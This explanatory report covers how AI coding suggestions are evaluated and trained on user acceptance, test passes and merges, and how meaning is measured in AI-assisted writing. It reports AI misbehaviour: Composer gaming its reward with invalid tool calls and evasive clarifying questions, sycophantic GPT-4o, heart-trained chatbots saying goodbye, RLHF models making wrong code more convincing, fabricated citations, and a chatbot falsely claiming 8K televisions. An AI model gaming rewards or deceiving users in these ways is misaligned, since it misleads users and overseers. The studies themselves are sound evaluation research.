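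The 51 undecided patches show that errors of meaning can be hard to identify even when the code, the request and a reference solution are available. One patch addressed a crash that occurred when users saved a chart made with the plotting library Matplotlib. After the agent's fix, a reloaded chart had lost its link to the object that draws it, while the developers' fix kept the link available. The issue did not specify whether the link should be kept. The developers' patch is evidence of what they wanted, but they might also have accepted the agent's version.

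Most commonly, in 47% of the sample, both patches made the same change but implemented it differently. In another 27%, the patches differed because the agent had changed something extra, such as adding special handling for an unusual input. In only 5%, they differed because the agent had left something out. Extra changes were also responsible for 8 of the 22 incorrect patches. A reviewer who checks only whether the agent made the change requested in the issue could easily overlook these additions.

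Wang and colleagues estimate from the sample that about 11% of all passing patches were incorrect, which inflated the agents' scores by about six percentage points. This estimate counts none of the undecided patches as errors. If all of them were errors, the share would be about 31%. The wrong-acceptance share in the earlier formulas was probably between 11% and 31% for these tests, although PatchDiff may also have missed some errors.

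In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested patches from the 30 leading agents on SWE-bench Verified. They had language models write additional tests for lines of code that the existing tests did not reach. They also had a model write plausible but wrong variants of each developer-written patch, then added tests to catch the variants that still passed. Of 11,041 patches that had passed the original tests, 2,184 (20%) failed the stronger ones. The top agent fell from first place to fifth as its score dropped from 78.8% to 62.2%.

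In one task, the web framework Django had to pass a database password to another program, which accepts only text. The developers' patch converted the password to text first. Twenty-five of the agents' patches did not, but they passed because the password in the original test, "secret", was already text. They would have failed with a password stored as a number.

The 20% figure depends on what the new tests require. The request in the Django task was to change how the program receives the password, so it's debatable whether it included support for numeric passwords, although the developers would presumably have wanted that support. Yu and colleagues had three language models vote on whether each variant was really wrong, and they loosened tests that rejected acceptable alternatives. These precautions reduce the number of unfair tests but can't establish what the developers would have accepted.

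### Tests that fail correct work

Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI had experienced engineers examine 138 tasks in SWE-bench Verified that its o3 model did not solve consistently. They found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of these tasks. In one task, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, whose name does not appear in the issue, so an agent can fix the problem with a differently named function and still fail. In another, the tests check all three issues that the developers' pull request resolved, although the task description covers only one.

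Some models pass such tests anyway because the original fix was in their training data. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from the description alone. For one of them, the tests require a parameter called `edit_only`, and the model's written reasoning shows that it recalled the parameter from a later version of the software, so a pass on that task is partly evidence of memory.

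OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing the benchmark later in 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as possibly faulty. Researchers working with AI agents then judged 200 tasks (27.4%) to be broken, while human engineers, five to a task, judged 249 (34.1%) to be broken. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken overall.

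The audit found four main kinds of fault. Some tests required implementation details that the description didn't mention, and some descriptions left out whole requirements that the tests enforced. Other descriptions were misleading. The fourth kind was weak tests, which checked too little, so an incomplete solution could pass. The engineers chose weak tests as the most common fault for 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1% in the review with AI agents.

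These shares can't be compared directly with the 11% and 20% of passing patches that turned out to be wrong. Wang and colleagues and Yu and colleagues started from patches that passed, so they could find only tests that were too weak. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified started from tasks that a strong model often failed, where overly strict tests are most likely to turn up. A task can also have both faults, for example if its tests require a specific function name but never check what the function returns.

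Datacurve, whose DeepSWE benchmark competes with SWE-Bench Pro, estimated how often each benchmark misgrades solutions. It drew 30 tasks at random from each, ran agents on them and had an LLM judge whether each solution was correct. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* reports that SWE-Bench Pro accepted wrong solutions 8.5% of the time and rejected correct ones 24% of the time, compared with 0.3% and 1.1% for DeepSWE.

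If the SWE-Bench Pro rates hold generally, h is 0.76 and 1 − c is 0.085. The effect on the score then depends on the agent:

| Tasks the agent really solves | Score | Share of passes that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 15% | 50% |
| 26% | 26% | 24% |
| 60% | 49% | 7% |
| 90% | 69% | 1% |

Weak agents score too high and strong ones too low. An agent that solves 26% of the tasks gets the right score only because the wrong solutions that pass offset the correct ones that fail, and about a quarter of its passes are still wrong. A perfect agent would score 76%. The best models have reached 80.3% on SWE-Bench Pro, so either the 30 tasks were not typical or the models have learned to guess or remember details that the task descriptions leave out.

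Datacurve had a commercial interest in the comparison, and its own tests have gaps. *Veritas* (2026) audited 106 DeepSWE tasks by removing one piece at a time from the reference solution. In 36 of them, a solution with a piece missing still got full marks. Some of the missing pieces may have been unnecessary. It is also possible that agents rarely make the omissions the audit tried. That would explain how DeepSWE could accept very few wrong solutions in Datacurve's sample even though its tests are easy to get past.

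### After the merge

A merge ought to be a better sign of correctness than passing the tests, because somebody has to take responsibility for the change. But Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026), in *Who Finishes the Job?*, cite a finding by Duma and colleagues that 61.4% of pull requests from agents had no record of a human review. Some people may have read the code without leaving a comment, while others probably saw that the tests had passed and merged it.

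Takerngsaksiri and colleagues measured how often a later pull request fixed an earlier merged one in popular open-source projects. They looked for fixes merged by developers or agents within 30 days that changed at least one of the same files. Many such fixes are unrelated to the earlier change, so the researchers had a language model compare each pair. A person checked a sample of the pairs that the model labeled direct fixes and confirmed 90% of them.

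| | From agents | From people |
|---|---|---|
| Merged pull requests | 2,012 | 4,063 |
| Followed by a possible fix | 20.9% | 14.7% |
| Followed by a confirmed fix | 3.68% | 2.34% |

Within the same project, the odds of a confirmed fix were 1.62 times as high for agents' pull requests as for people's (confidence interval 1.10 to 2.39). The percentages are minimums, since they leave out fixes that took longer than a month, changed different files or were part of a larger update.

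Xia and Miller (2026), in *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, followed lines of code in 182 projects for up to a year. Developers and agents changed or removed agent-written lines at about the same rate as human-written ones (hazard ratio 1.11, confidence interval 0.85 to 1.45), but they changed agent-written lines to correct a problem at a 49% higher rate, mostly to fix bugs. After 180 days, bug fixes had changed 4.0% of agent-written lines and 2.7% of human-written ones. Measuring only how much code was retained would not have shown this difference.

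The result depends on correctly identifying why somebody changed a line. Xia and Miller used rules based on file types and the words in commit messages, with a language model for unclear cases. Their labels agreed very closely with one researcher's on a sample of 100 commits. But when *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* applied their design to different projects, the finding about corrections depended on how the changes were classified. In that study, language models agreed with human labels much better than keyword rules did. The extra corrections are therefore plausible but not firmly established.

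Both studies also leave open why agents' code gets more fixes. It may contain more errors, or people may examine it more closely because they know that an agent wrote it. Fixes may also take less effort when an agent can write them. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found that the agent that wrote the original change also opened 69.6% of the confirmed fixes for agents' code. Some of those fixes may have corrected small faults that a human author would have left alone.

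Developers may revert a merged change, undoing it completely, because it failed, but *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (2026) warns that apparent reverts can also result from a redesign or other routine maintenance. Xia and Miller estimated a 42% higher revert rate for agents' lines, but the confidence interval ran from 43% lower to about three and a half times as high. *Will It Survive?* cites a study by Kraishan in which developers reverted pull requests from one agent, Devin, more often than those from people.

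A decision not to merge is no more reliable as a sign of error. *Why Are AI Agent Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?* (2026) examined 8,106 pull requests in which agents attempted fixes. Some remained unmerged because they failed tests or were incomplete, others because of timing or the way the project worked. Peralta and colleagues, cited by Takerngsaksiri and colleagues, found that only 35.7% of rejected pull requests were clear failures by the agent.

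### Is a merge better evidence than a pass?

These studies can't show whether merged code is correct more often than code that passed the benchmark's tests. Roughly 4% of agents' merged pull requests had a confirmed fix within a month, whereas 11% or more of the patches that passed the tests were wrong. But the 4% counts only errors that somebody noticed and fixed. If 11% of the merged changes were also wrong, developers would have fixed about a third of those in the first month and left the rest in use. The agents, projects and tasks also differed between the studies.

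METR's experiment is better evidence that human review adds something, because the maintainers found functional errors in patches that had passed the tests. But METR paid them by the hour, with a bonus if their peers rated their reviews highly. A maintainer who merges an agent's work at the end of a long day may be much less careful.

Some evidence from ordinary projects suggests that review matters. Xia and Miller compared how often agents' lines and people's lines were changed. They found that the ratio of the agents' rate to the people's rate was about 6% higher for every additional 10 percentage points of pull requests that a project merged without review. These rates count all changes, not just corrections, and the project characteristics they studied explained only 6% of the variation between projects. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found that, among changes of similar size in the same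 project, those with more review comments were more likely to need a fix. This doesn't mean that review is harmful, because difficult changes probably attract more comments and also go wrong more often.

A merge after careful review is probably better evidence than passing tests that the code does what the requester meant, particularly if the reviewer also wrote the request. A merge without careful review may add little evidence beyond the test results. Even a careful reviewer may misjudge what a colleague meant, unless the colleague has confirmed a specification.

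## What happens when a system is trained on acceptance

Companies also use acceptance data to train the models that produce the suggestions, usually through reinforcement learning. The model tries varied outputs, each output gets a numerical reward, and the training algorithm makes outputs like the high-scoring ones more likely. If the reward is based on acceptance, a suggestion with an error the user doesn't notice gets the same reward as a correct one.

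### From metric to reward

Cursor Tab is the code-completion model in the Cursor editor. It runs whenever a programmer types a character or moves the cursor, which adds up to more than 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain how they train it on whether users press Tab. Suppose the model should show a suggestion only if the chance of acceptance is at least 25%. They give these rewards:

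| Outcome | Reward |
|---|---|
| The user accepts the suggestion | 0.75 |
| The user rejects the suggestion | −0.25 |
| The model shows nothing | 0 |

If A is the chance of acceptance, showing the suggestion earns on average:

0.75A − 0.25(1 − A) = A − 0.25

This is positive only when A is above 25%, so the model does best by showing only suggestions above that threshold. The same construction works for any threshold t, with a reward of 1 − t for an acceptance and −t for a rejection.

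The reward formula does not include correctness. A wrong suggestion with a 50% chance of acceptance earns 0.25 on average, while a right one with a 20% chance loses 0.05. A model trained on this reward alone would learn to show the wrong suggestion and withhold the right one.

In the notation used for Teams A and B, a right suggestion earns h − 0.25 on average and a wrong one earns (1 − c) − 0.25. Wrong suggestions therefore earn a positive average reward whenever users catch fewer than 75% of them. The programmers who judged AI-generated assertions caught 49% of the incorrect ones, so an incorrect assertion would have earned 0.26. A correct one would have earned 0.49, so training would still have favoured correct assertions overall. A right suggestion earns h + c − 1 more than a wrong one, which is 0.70 for Team A but only 0.35 for Team B, whose programmers catch fewer errors. These are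 averages, and a particular error earns more than the right code if it looks more convincing.

Jackson and colleagues present the three numbers as a simplification. Their actual reward also accounts for the suggestion's size and the possibility of jumping elsewhere in the code to suggest more. The training method needs data from the version being trained, so Cursor releases new versions throughout the day. Releasing one and collecting its data takes 1.5 to 2 hours.

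A filter like the one Mozannar and colleagues built can only hide suggestions, but Cursor's method changes the model that writes them. The new model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. If both versions received the same number of requests, the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01). The main benefit was probably that programmers were interrupted by fewer suggestions they didn't want. Jackson and colleagues do not report the starting acceptance rate, how long the accepted code stayed in place or whether it was correct.

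### Short suggestions and long ones

Mozannar and colleagues tested what would happen if an assistant used predicted acceptance to choose which suggestion to show, as well as whether to show one. They trained a model on Copilot logs to predict acceptance from the existing code and the suggestion. For each of 164 Python problems with known solutions, they cut the solution off after every token (a word or part of a word) and treated each resulting fragment as a candidate suggestion. If the solution was `return np.mean(x)`, one candidate would be `return`.

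When the model was given only the problem description, its scores didn't clearly favor any length. When it was also given at least the first line of the solution, the highest-scoring candidate ended within the first fifth of the solution for over 60 problems, and for at least 40 it was a single token. Every candidate was the beginning of a correct solution, so the model was scoring fragments above complete, correct code.

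Short suggestions have an advantage because they contain fewer places to go wrong. Suppose that each line of a seven-line function independently has a 90% chance of being what the programmer wants, and that the programmer accepts only code that is entirely right. The first line alone has a 90% chance of acceptance, but the whole function has a 48% chance. Under Cursor's simplified reward, suggesting the whole function earns 0.23 on average. Suggesting a single line earns 0.65, and the assistant can then offer the next one. This is presumably one reason Cursor's actual reward accounts for a suggestion's size.

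The experiment is limited because the prediction model had learned only from Copilot's suggestions, which may already have been short, and no programmer used the ranking. But GitHub describes a similar problem in its product. It originally optimized Copilot for the highest possible acceptance rate, then realized that this could favour many short, simple suggestions, so it began to optimize for accepted and retained characters as well. An early version of its new custom model, trained with reinforcement learning, then made completions too long by padding them with comments, and GitHub added a penalty for unnecessary comments.

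Counting retained characters gives longer suggestions appropriate credit, but it can also reward an unnoticed error. If programmers keep both versions of the monthly total, the incorrect 30-day version scores six characters higher because `today - timedelta(days=30)` is longer than `today.replace(day=1)`.

GitHub therefore combines usage data with other checks. It inserts completions into well-tested projects and measures how often the code builds and passes the tests. An LLM judge scores quality, relevance and helpfulness, and GitHub's own developers try the model in their work. GitHub compares versions among users only after these checks. The tests can catch a mistake such as `dataet` for `dataset`. The judge can flag code that doesn't fit its surroundings, but it has little more evidence than the completion model about which orders the programmer wanted to count.

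GitHub gives a judge model a larger role in training next edit suggestions, a Copilot feature that predicts the programmer's next change. A large reasoning model grades the suggestions during training, and the developers revise its criteria when they find new kinds of unhelpful edit. Usage still helps decide which version to release. GitHub tested nearly thirty candidates over the summer, but none was strong enough to replace the version released in May. In November, a new version did well enough in a comparison among users. It showed 24.5% fewer suggestions and had a 26.5% higher acceptance rate, so users accepted about 4% fewer suggestions in total. They also hid suggestions 25.6% less often. As with Cursor Tab, these figures suggest fewer unwanted interruptions but don't show whether the accepted edits were right.

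### Training an agent on users' responses

In March 2026, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, described how Cursor applies a similar approach to Composer, the model behind its coding agent. Developers usually train such models in simulated coding environments, but it is much easier to simulate a computer than the person using it. Cursor therefore trains on real sessions, in rounds of about five hours:

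1. Users work with the current version, and Cursor collects billions of tokens from their sessions.
2. The training system converts the users' responses into rewards and updates the model.
3. Cursor runs the new version on its tests, including a benchmark called CursorBench, to look for significant declines.
4. If the results are good, the new version goes to users and the next round begins.

In a comparison among users, this training increased the persistence of the agent's edits in the codebase by 2.28% and reduced follow-up messages expressing dissatisfaction by 3.13%. Response time also fell by 10.3%, which may itself have made users less likely to complain. Jackson and colleagues don't give the starting levels or margins of error, so it's hard to know how much the experience improved.

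Cursor also describes two ways in which Composer gamed the reward. An agent reads files and runs commands by issuing tool calls. The training system originally discarded any example with an invalid call, so Composer wasn't penalized for failing a task if it had issued one. It learned to issue invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by including those calls as negative examples.

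The second case involved clarifying questions. Part of Composer's reward depended on its edits, so a bad edit could lower its score but asking a question instead could not. Composer learned to ask questions when an edit was risky, and its rate of editing fell. Cursor noticed the decline through monitoring and changed the reward to stabilize the editing rate.

In both cases, Composer had learned to take an action that scored zero when the alternative would probably score below zero. Cursor Tab can also score zero by showing no suggestion, but its designers wanted it to do that when its confidence is low.

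Penalizing clarifying questions is risky. If the agent had asked the developer of the meme page what they meant by "paginate", it might not have built infinite scroll. A question would probably have helped with many of the other incomplete requests that Tang and colleagues found.

Other rewards can discourage questions. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a report on chat models in commercial use, found that users often gave a thumbs-up to the final answer but not to an early clarifying question. A model trained to predict thumbs-up therefore favoured long answers over questions. Users also tended to approve of messages at the end of a conversation, where flattery and good wishes are common. The developers used these predictions only as additional scores when ranking candidate responses, not as a direct reward.

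### Do real users expose gaming?

Jackson and colleagues argue that training on real use gives a model more opportunities to game its reward but also makes gaming harder to get away with. A model that cheats on a benchmark gets a higher score, but real users trying to finish their work are less likely to accept cheating, so each attempt becomes a bug report that developers can use to improve the training.

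This argument is convincing for failures that somebody can see. A broken tool call leaves a task unfinished. A fall in editing shows up on a chart, and Cursor credits its monitoring, not user complaints, with catching it. The argument does not extend to errors that users miss, because these produce no bug reports.

Suppose that users keep 88 of every 100 edits and complain about the other 12, all of which are wrong. One possible update fixes three of those errors. Another leaves the three errors in but makes them harder to notice. After either update, users keep 91 edits and complain about 9. A benchmark with known answers could distinguish the two updates if its tests were strong enough. Cursor's own tests should catch a general decline in correctness, but they are less likely to catch errors on requests unlike those in the benchmark.

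The problem is worse when people discover an error late, because Composer usually receives feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. If an accountant discovers the 30-day error at the end of the month, Cursor could have updated the model more than a hundred times since the programmer kept the code. Jackson and colleagues expect feedback to become clearer as agents take on longer tasks, because users will judge a complete result instead of a single edit. That may help with a missing feature or a broken button, but users who see only the result will have fewer chances to notice an error in the code.

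Even visible problems can get past a trial with real users. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. Among other changes, OpenAI had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. Users in a small trial seemed to like the model, while some expert testers thought its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI released it because of the positive user data, then began to withdraw it three days later.

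Wider use did help expose the problem quickly, which supports part of Cursor's argument. But excessive praise is visible to anyone reading the conversation, whereas a wrong date calculation can stay hidden until somebody checks the total.

### Training for a heart

Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, give unusually detailed results from training on approval. At Meta, they trained a reward model to predict whether a chatbot's message would get a "Love" reaction, a heart that users can add. Only about one message in 1,000 gets one. They then trained versions of a Llama model on a combination of helpfulness, safety and predicted hearts, changing only the weight on hearts:

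| | No weight | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in heart reactions | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Change in helpfulness score | – | −4% | −16% |
| Messages containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The helpfulness score came from another reward model, trained on the preferences of expert annotators. The paper's introduction describes the 28% gain as "maintaining helpfulness and safety", but the version with that gain lost the most helpfulness.

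Users often gave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. The version trained with the most weight on hearts sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to a user who hadn't finished. Per 100,000 messages, it received about 28 more hearts and said "bye" in about 2,100 more messages. Both heart-trained versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions.

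Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the reward model's average score correlated at 0.95 with the rate of hearts from real users, but the reward model was poor at distinguishing factual answers from non-factual ones. A company could therefore confirm that its reward predicts user behaviour very well and still have little protection against wrong answers. Han and colleagues suggest rewarding predicted hearts only when the helpfulness score is already high, so that a model can't make up for a less helpful answer with charm.

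### More convincing without being more correct

An earlier experiment tested whether training on human approval makes errors harder to catch. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) studied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which uses people's ratings, or a model of them, as the reward. In one task, the language model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a difficult problem.

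For the story questions, Wen and colleagues tried two reward models, one based on judgements of similar answers and one on general preferences between chatbots. For programming, people in a pilot study wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests to check a program, so the researchers rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests for the problem. The correlation between this reward and people's judgements (0.59) was almost as high as the correlation between different people's judgements (0.63).

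Then 35 people had three minutes to judge each answer, and 10 students had ten minutes to judge each program. They earned more for correct judgements.

| | Stories, task-specific reward | Stories, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval, in percentage points | +6.0 | +9.4 | +14.3 |
| Wrong outputs approved before training | 41.0% | 46.7% | 29.6% |
| Wrong outputs approved after training | 65.1% | 70.2% | 47.9% |

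Evaluators approved more of the output, but its correctness hardly changed. The share of wrong programs they caught fell from about 70% to 52%. They spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests, so they were not putting in less effort. Some of the model's wrong programs passed every test the evaluators wrote. Its wrong programs also tended to have more complicated logic and fewer separate functions, which made them harder to read. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness instead, correctness improved and the remaining errors misled evaluators much less often.

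Later work casts doubt on how far these results apply to ordinary training. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the training program had cut the stories so short that about 86–88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model did not receive the story at all, so it could reward a plausible argument but could not check whether the answer was right.

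Chandna and colleagues first reproduced the original pattern, in which the reward rose but accuracy did not. They then gave both models the full story, switched to a newer language model and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% (guessing would give 50%). When they cut the stories again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to 50%, but it no longer fell as the reward rose. The missing text therefore doesn't fully explain the original result, which also seems to depend on the model or the prompt.

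They repeated only one of the three experiments and did not ask people to judge the new outputs. They did not rerun the programming experiment, but they found that its training program had cut off about a third of the problem descriptions. The program also limited the length of the answers, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable code. Wen and colleagues told them that the limited information was part of the design, since real evaluators also lack the time to check everything.

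The 2024 results are therefore weak evidence about training in which the reward model has the information it needs. They are more relevant when it lacks that information, which is partly the case for a reward based on logs of accepted code. Programmers know what they meant and will reject some errors, so the reward still carries some information about meaning. Chandna and colleagues accept the general risk and say that training on user feedback has already led to misleading behaviour in products.

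Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, looked for signs of the same problem in published models by giving 900 questions to models at different stages of training. Citation fabrication rose from 4.8% before fine-tuning to 56.7% after it, and asking for sources increased it sharply in the fine-tuned models. A simple preference model, given only surface features of the citations and no information about whether they existed, preferred the fine-tuned models' output 86% of the time, mainly because that output contained more citations.

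This fits the idea that rewarding well-sourced answers encourages fake sources, but Naboulsi concludes only that this explanation is possible. The models may have been following the instruction to provide citations. A preregistered prediction that fabrication would rise most where it was most tempting also failed. To establish the cause, researchers would have to change the reward during training and see whether fabrication changed with it.

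### Rewarding something closer to the goal

One countermeasure is to use several measures instead of a single reaction. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) predicts a range of user behaviours over different periods, so that developers can see which one a model is exploiting and adjust the reward for it. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) studied models trained to change people's beliefs. Rewarding only changes in belief substantially increased misaligned behaviour. Both the model's conduct and its persuasiveness could improve when training combined guidance on acceptable strategies, a better starting model and a reward that also depended on how the model persuaded people.

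In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) changed when the evaluator gives feedback. In their main experiment, a chatbot advised simulated customers who each wanted a product with a particular feature. Only the chatbot could see each product's details. A customer's true benefit was −1 for buying a product without the feature and 0 for buying nothing. For a product with the feature, it was the lowest price of a suitable product divided by the price the customer paid, so the best possible purchase scored 1.

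When the chatbot was trained on ratings given right after the conversation, satisfaction rose during training while the true benefit fell below zero. In one example, the chatbot claimed that two televisions had the 8K resolution the customer wanted, although neither did. Liang and colleagues then simulated the purchase and asked for a rating only after showing the evaluator what the customer had received. The true benefit rose along with satisfaction, and the chatbot admitted that none of the televisions had 8K. A language model played both the customer and the evaluator during training, but a separate study with real people found that training with simulated outcomes improved their outcomes and satisfaction too.

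The method works because a false claim can make a simulated customer expect the right television without changing which one arrives. A coding assistant could do something similar by running the 30-day function on sample orders before asking for approval. A programmer who saw an order from 13 February in the total for March would be much more likely to reject the function. The simulated shop had an advantage, though, because the researchers had specified what each customer wanted. The programmer still has to look at the orders and recognize that one doesn't belong.

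## Measuring whether assisted writing says what the writer meant

Outside a simulation, researchers have to find out what somebody meant to say, then judge whether the finished text expresses it. Frisch and colleagues propose four ways to do this for communication aids:

- Software compares the finished text with a known intended message and scores how similar they are in meaning.
- Users judge, during a study, how well the text matches what they meant.
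- Users review logs of their own messages later, and rate how accurate the AI-assisted ones were and how much control they kept.
- Researchers test whether a message did its job, such as conveying an idea or getting a request carried out.

Frisch and colleagues have not yet validated these proposals with AAC users. Much of the evidence about the first method comes from speech recognition, where the software's text may also differ from what a person said.

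### Similarity as an angle

An embedding model turns a piece of text into a long list of numbers, called a vector. Developers train the model so that texts with related content get vectors that point in similar directions. Cosine similarity measures how closely the directions of two vectors, u and v, agree:

cosine similarity = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

The top of the fraction multiplies the numbers in the same positions in the two vectors and adds up the results. Dividing by the product of the vectors' lengths makes the score depend only on direction. Two vectors that point the same way score 1, and two at right angles score 0. Real vectors contain hundreds of numbers, but the calculation is the same with two. For example, (3, 4) and (4, 3) score (12 + 12) / (5 × 5), or 0.96. A researcher then picks a threshold, such as 0.8, and treats any pair above it as having the same meaning.

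A similarity score can give credit for a paraphrase that exact match would reject, but closely related texts can still disagree. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) points out that the usual definition of semantic similarity rests mainly on topic and leaves out negation. Frias (2026) adds in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* that people can often reverse an instruction by changing one word, while restating it faithfully can replace nearly all of them. A score that is sensitive to wording will therefore tend to rate the reversal as closer to the original than the faithful restatement.

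Frias tested a check, used in a working AI system, that compares a rewritten instruction with the original and raises an alarm if their cosine similarity is below 0.60. It missed all 56 changes that broke the meaning, and none scored below 0.83. Two instructions that were identical except that one began "Withhold the study drug" and the other "Administer the study drug" scored 0.96. The check did worst with weakened obligations ("must" changed to "should") and altered quantities. The test sets were small and came from one project, but the scores were so far above the threshold that more examples would probably not have changed the result.

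The vectors do contain some information about negation. When Frias compared reversals and paraphrases that shared equally many words with the original, the two best models gave a randomly chosen paraphrase a higher score than a randomly chosen reversal 79–90% of the time. Michail, Psychias and colleagues (2026), in *ALEE*, altered English sentences in four ways and tested whether embedding models still placed a translation of each original sentence closer to the original than to the altered version. Negation was the easiest change to detect. Models had more trouble when the altered sentence swapped who did what to whom, replaced a word with its opposite or used a more general term. An earlier English test, *Sentence Smith* (2025), had found negation harder than swapped roles, with models failing 29% of the time on negation and 21% on swapped roles. The tests and models differ, so the change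 in order may not reflect progress.

Both tests are also easier than the task of a researcher who studies assisted writing. They require judging which of two sentences is closer to a third, whereas the researcher must decide whether one finished sentence is close enough to what the writer meant.

Embedding models have even more trouble with numbers. *Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (Deng, Duan and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 models on questions such as "Who owns over 15% of the company?", each with two answers that differed only in the number, such as 20% and 5%. The models placed the right answer closer to the question 54% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. The test used financial sentences, but a comparison of embeddings could also fail to detect that a patient's device had changed "10 mg" to "100 mg". *Knowledge Editing for Multi-Hop Question Answering Using Semantic Analysis* (2025)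 reports that embeddings also make it difficult to tell whether similar names refer to the same person, so a request to phone John Carver could pass as a request to phone John Carter.

### Asking a language model

Another approach is to test whether two sentences each follow from the other. If they do, they mean much the same. *Aligning ASR Evaluation with Human and LLM Judgments* (Phukon, Zheng and Hasegawa-Johnson, 2025) combines this two-way test with similarity of sound and BERTScore, which compares the embeddings of individual words in context. On its own, BERTScore gave 0.87 to "The project deadline is flexible" and "The project deadline is not flexible". Six people rated 100 transcripts of people with dysarthria, a speech disorder caused by poor muscle control, for intelligibility and preserved meaning. The combined score correlated with their ratings at 0.89. Similarity of sound contributed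 nearly a third of the score, presumably because a reader can often work out a misheard word. Similarity of sound would help less with a fluent suggestion that has the wrong meaning.

An LLM judge can take the whole conversation into account. Ellis, Joselowitz and colleagues (2025), in *WER is Unaware*, built one to assess errors in transcripts of patients talking to doctors. The prompt gives the judge two versions of a conversation, one accurate and one from speech recognition software. The judge has to decide whether a clinician who read only the second would understand the patient differently or make a different medical decision. It explains its reasoning and then chooses 0 (no clinical impact), 1 (minor) or 2 (significant), with examples of each in the prompt. They developed and checked it as follows:

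1. Two eye doctors separately labelled 298 pairs. They agreed on 79% and then settled the rest by discussion.
2. An optimization program revised the prompt using 218 of the pairs, with heavy penalties for missing a significant error, and used another 30 to choose between versions.
3. The researchers compared the judge with the doctors' agreed labels on the remaining 50 pairs.

The judge matched 90% of the agreed labels (confidence interval 82% to 96%). One doctor's original labels matched 94% and the other's 80%, so the judge did about as well as a doctor working alone.

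Research on disordered speech is closer to AAC. Tomanek, Cave and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models as a Proxy For Human Evaluation*, trained language models to judge whether transcripts were still comprehensible, and found them much better stand-ins for human evaluators than the usual metrics. Tomanek and Martín (2024), in *Assessing ASR performance with meaning preservation*, describe a dataset of 4,731 faulty transcripts, each paired with the correct text and a person's yes-or-no label for whether the meaning survived. The researchers kept a tenth for testing. Given a random pair of transcripts, one that preserved the meaning and one that didn't, the language model scored the first higher about 90% of the time. A far smaller model reached 88%, and about 89% in French and Spanish, although those tests covered only ten French speakers and six Spanish speakers.

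Nagpal, Venugopalan and colleagues (2025), in *Speech Recognition with LLMs Adapted to Disordered Speech Using Reinforcement Learning*, used a similar judge as a reward. They trained one speech recognition model to reduce word errors and another to score well with the judge as well. A speech-language pathologist then assessed 220 examples and found no severe error in 29% of the first model's transcripts and 40% of the second's, so the added reward did help preserve meaning, at least in one expert's opinion. The judge's ratings matched the pathologist's on 85.9% of the first model's transcripts and 81.4% of the second's. The drop could be an early sign that the second model was learning to satisfy the judge without preserving meaning, but with so few examples it could also be chance.

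*Do LLMs Reliably Identify Correct Information Units in Aphasic Discourse?* (2026) warns that a model may agree well with human raters on mild aphasia but much less on severe aphasia, where speech contains more fragments and invented words. Experienced raters may also recover meanings that novices miss, so the measured agreement depends on whose ratings are used as the standard.

Even a good judge can give a misleading total when errors are rare. Suppose that 5% of a user's messages contain an error of meaning, and that a judge flags 90% of the wrong messages and 10% of the right ones. Out of 1,000 messages, it flags 45 wrong ones and 95 right ones. Anyone who reported the 14% it flagged as the wrong-acceptance share would be nearly three times too high. If researchers have measured both of the judge's rates, they can correct for this:

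wrong-acceptance share = (share flagged − false alarm rate) / (detection rate − false alarm rate)

Here that gives (0.14 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10), or 5%. The rates should come from messages like the ones in the study, because a judge that performs well on garbled transcripts may do worse on fluent suggestions, where nothing looks out of place.

### A judge without users

In *Multi-System Cognitive Steering for Generative Communication*, Lacosse, Tano and McNamee (2026) use the term "cognitive misalignment" for the difference between the message a user intends and the AI's interpretation of that intent. Their example is the initials "hwtgoap", which could stand for "he wanted to go out and play" or "how we think governs our actual perception".

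No AAC users took part in their study. The intended messages came from two collections. For the first, software chose a scene, an object in it, an emotion and a reason for speaking, and a language model wrote a sentence to fit. The second came from 150 conversations in which crowdworkers discussed photographs. The researchers shortened every word to its first letter, except for ten common words, including "not". They asked Gemini 3 Pro for five expansions of each abbreviation and gave it more context in stages. A much smaller model, OLMo-2-13B, then judged whether an expansion had the same meaning, sentiment and intent as the original sentence.

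With context, the judge accepted at least one of the five expansions for 88% of the generated sentences and 73% of the crowdworkers' opening lines. For the opening lines, that was about twice the rate without context. Information about which objects were in the photograph helped most.

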